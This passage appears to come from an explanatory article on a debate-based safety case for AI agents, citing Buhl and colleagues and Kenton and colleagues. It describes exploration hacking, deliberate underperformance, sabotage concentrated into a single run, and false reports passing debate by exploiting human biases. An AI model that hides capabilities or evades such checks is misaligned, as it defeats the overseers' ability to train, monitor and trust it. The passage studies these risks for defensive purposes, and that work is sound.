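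The third requirement is that the model explores honestly. Training can reinforce only what a model tries. A critic that never mentions a certain kind of flaw will never be rewarded for mentioning it, and its training may look complete. This is called exploration hacking. One proposed test is to hold the generator fixed and keep training the critic. If the generator's reward doesn't fall much, the generator was probably not avoiding better strategies. But the test is weak evidence if the critic is also holding back. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking and call this a major gap.

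Kenton and colleagues ran a milder test by telling the generator to give wrong answers. Despite the instruction, training raised accuracy to a similar peak. The generator must still have produced correct solutions often enough for the judge to reward them, which a model deliberately avoiding them would not do.

Finally, the remaining errors must be tolerable in use. Buhl and colleagues would keep training the agent while it works, so that its error rate doesn't drift upwards, and estimate how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and sabotage takes ten bad ones. If each action has a 0.1% probability of being bad, independently of the others, the chance of ten or more bad actions in a run is about one in nine million. If the probability is 1%, that chance rises to 54%. These figures depend on independence, because an agent could also average 0.1%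 by behaving perfectly in 99 runs and taking 100 bad actions in the next.

The company could also run several debates on each finished report and accept it only if it passes all of them. If a false report passes one debate 10% of the time, it passes all five of five independent debates once in 100,000 attempts. If it passes because it exploits a consistent human bias, five debates may be no better than one.

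Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and the best debate-trained model in Kenton and colleagues' experiment still got a quarter of its problems wrong. Many of those errors were probably unintentional mistakes on hard mathematics, but they all count as dishonesty in the safety argument because nobody can tell which were deliberate. The argument also applies only where a few bad actions can't cause a disaster. An agent that could do irreversible harm with one action would need a guarantee about its worst behaviour, which continued training can't provide because the correction would come after the harm.
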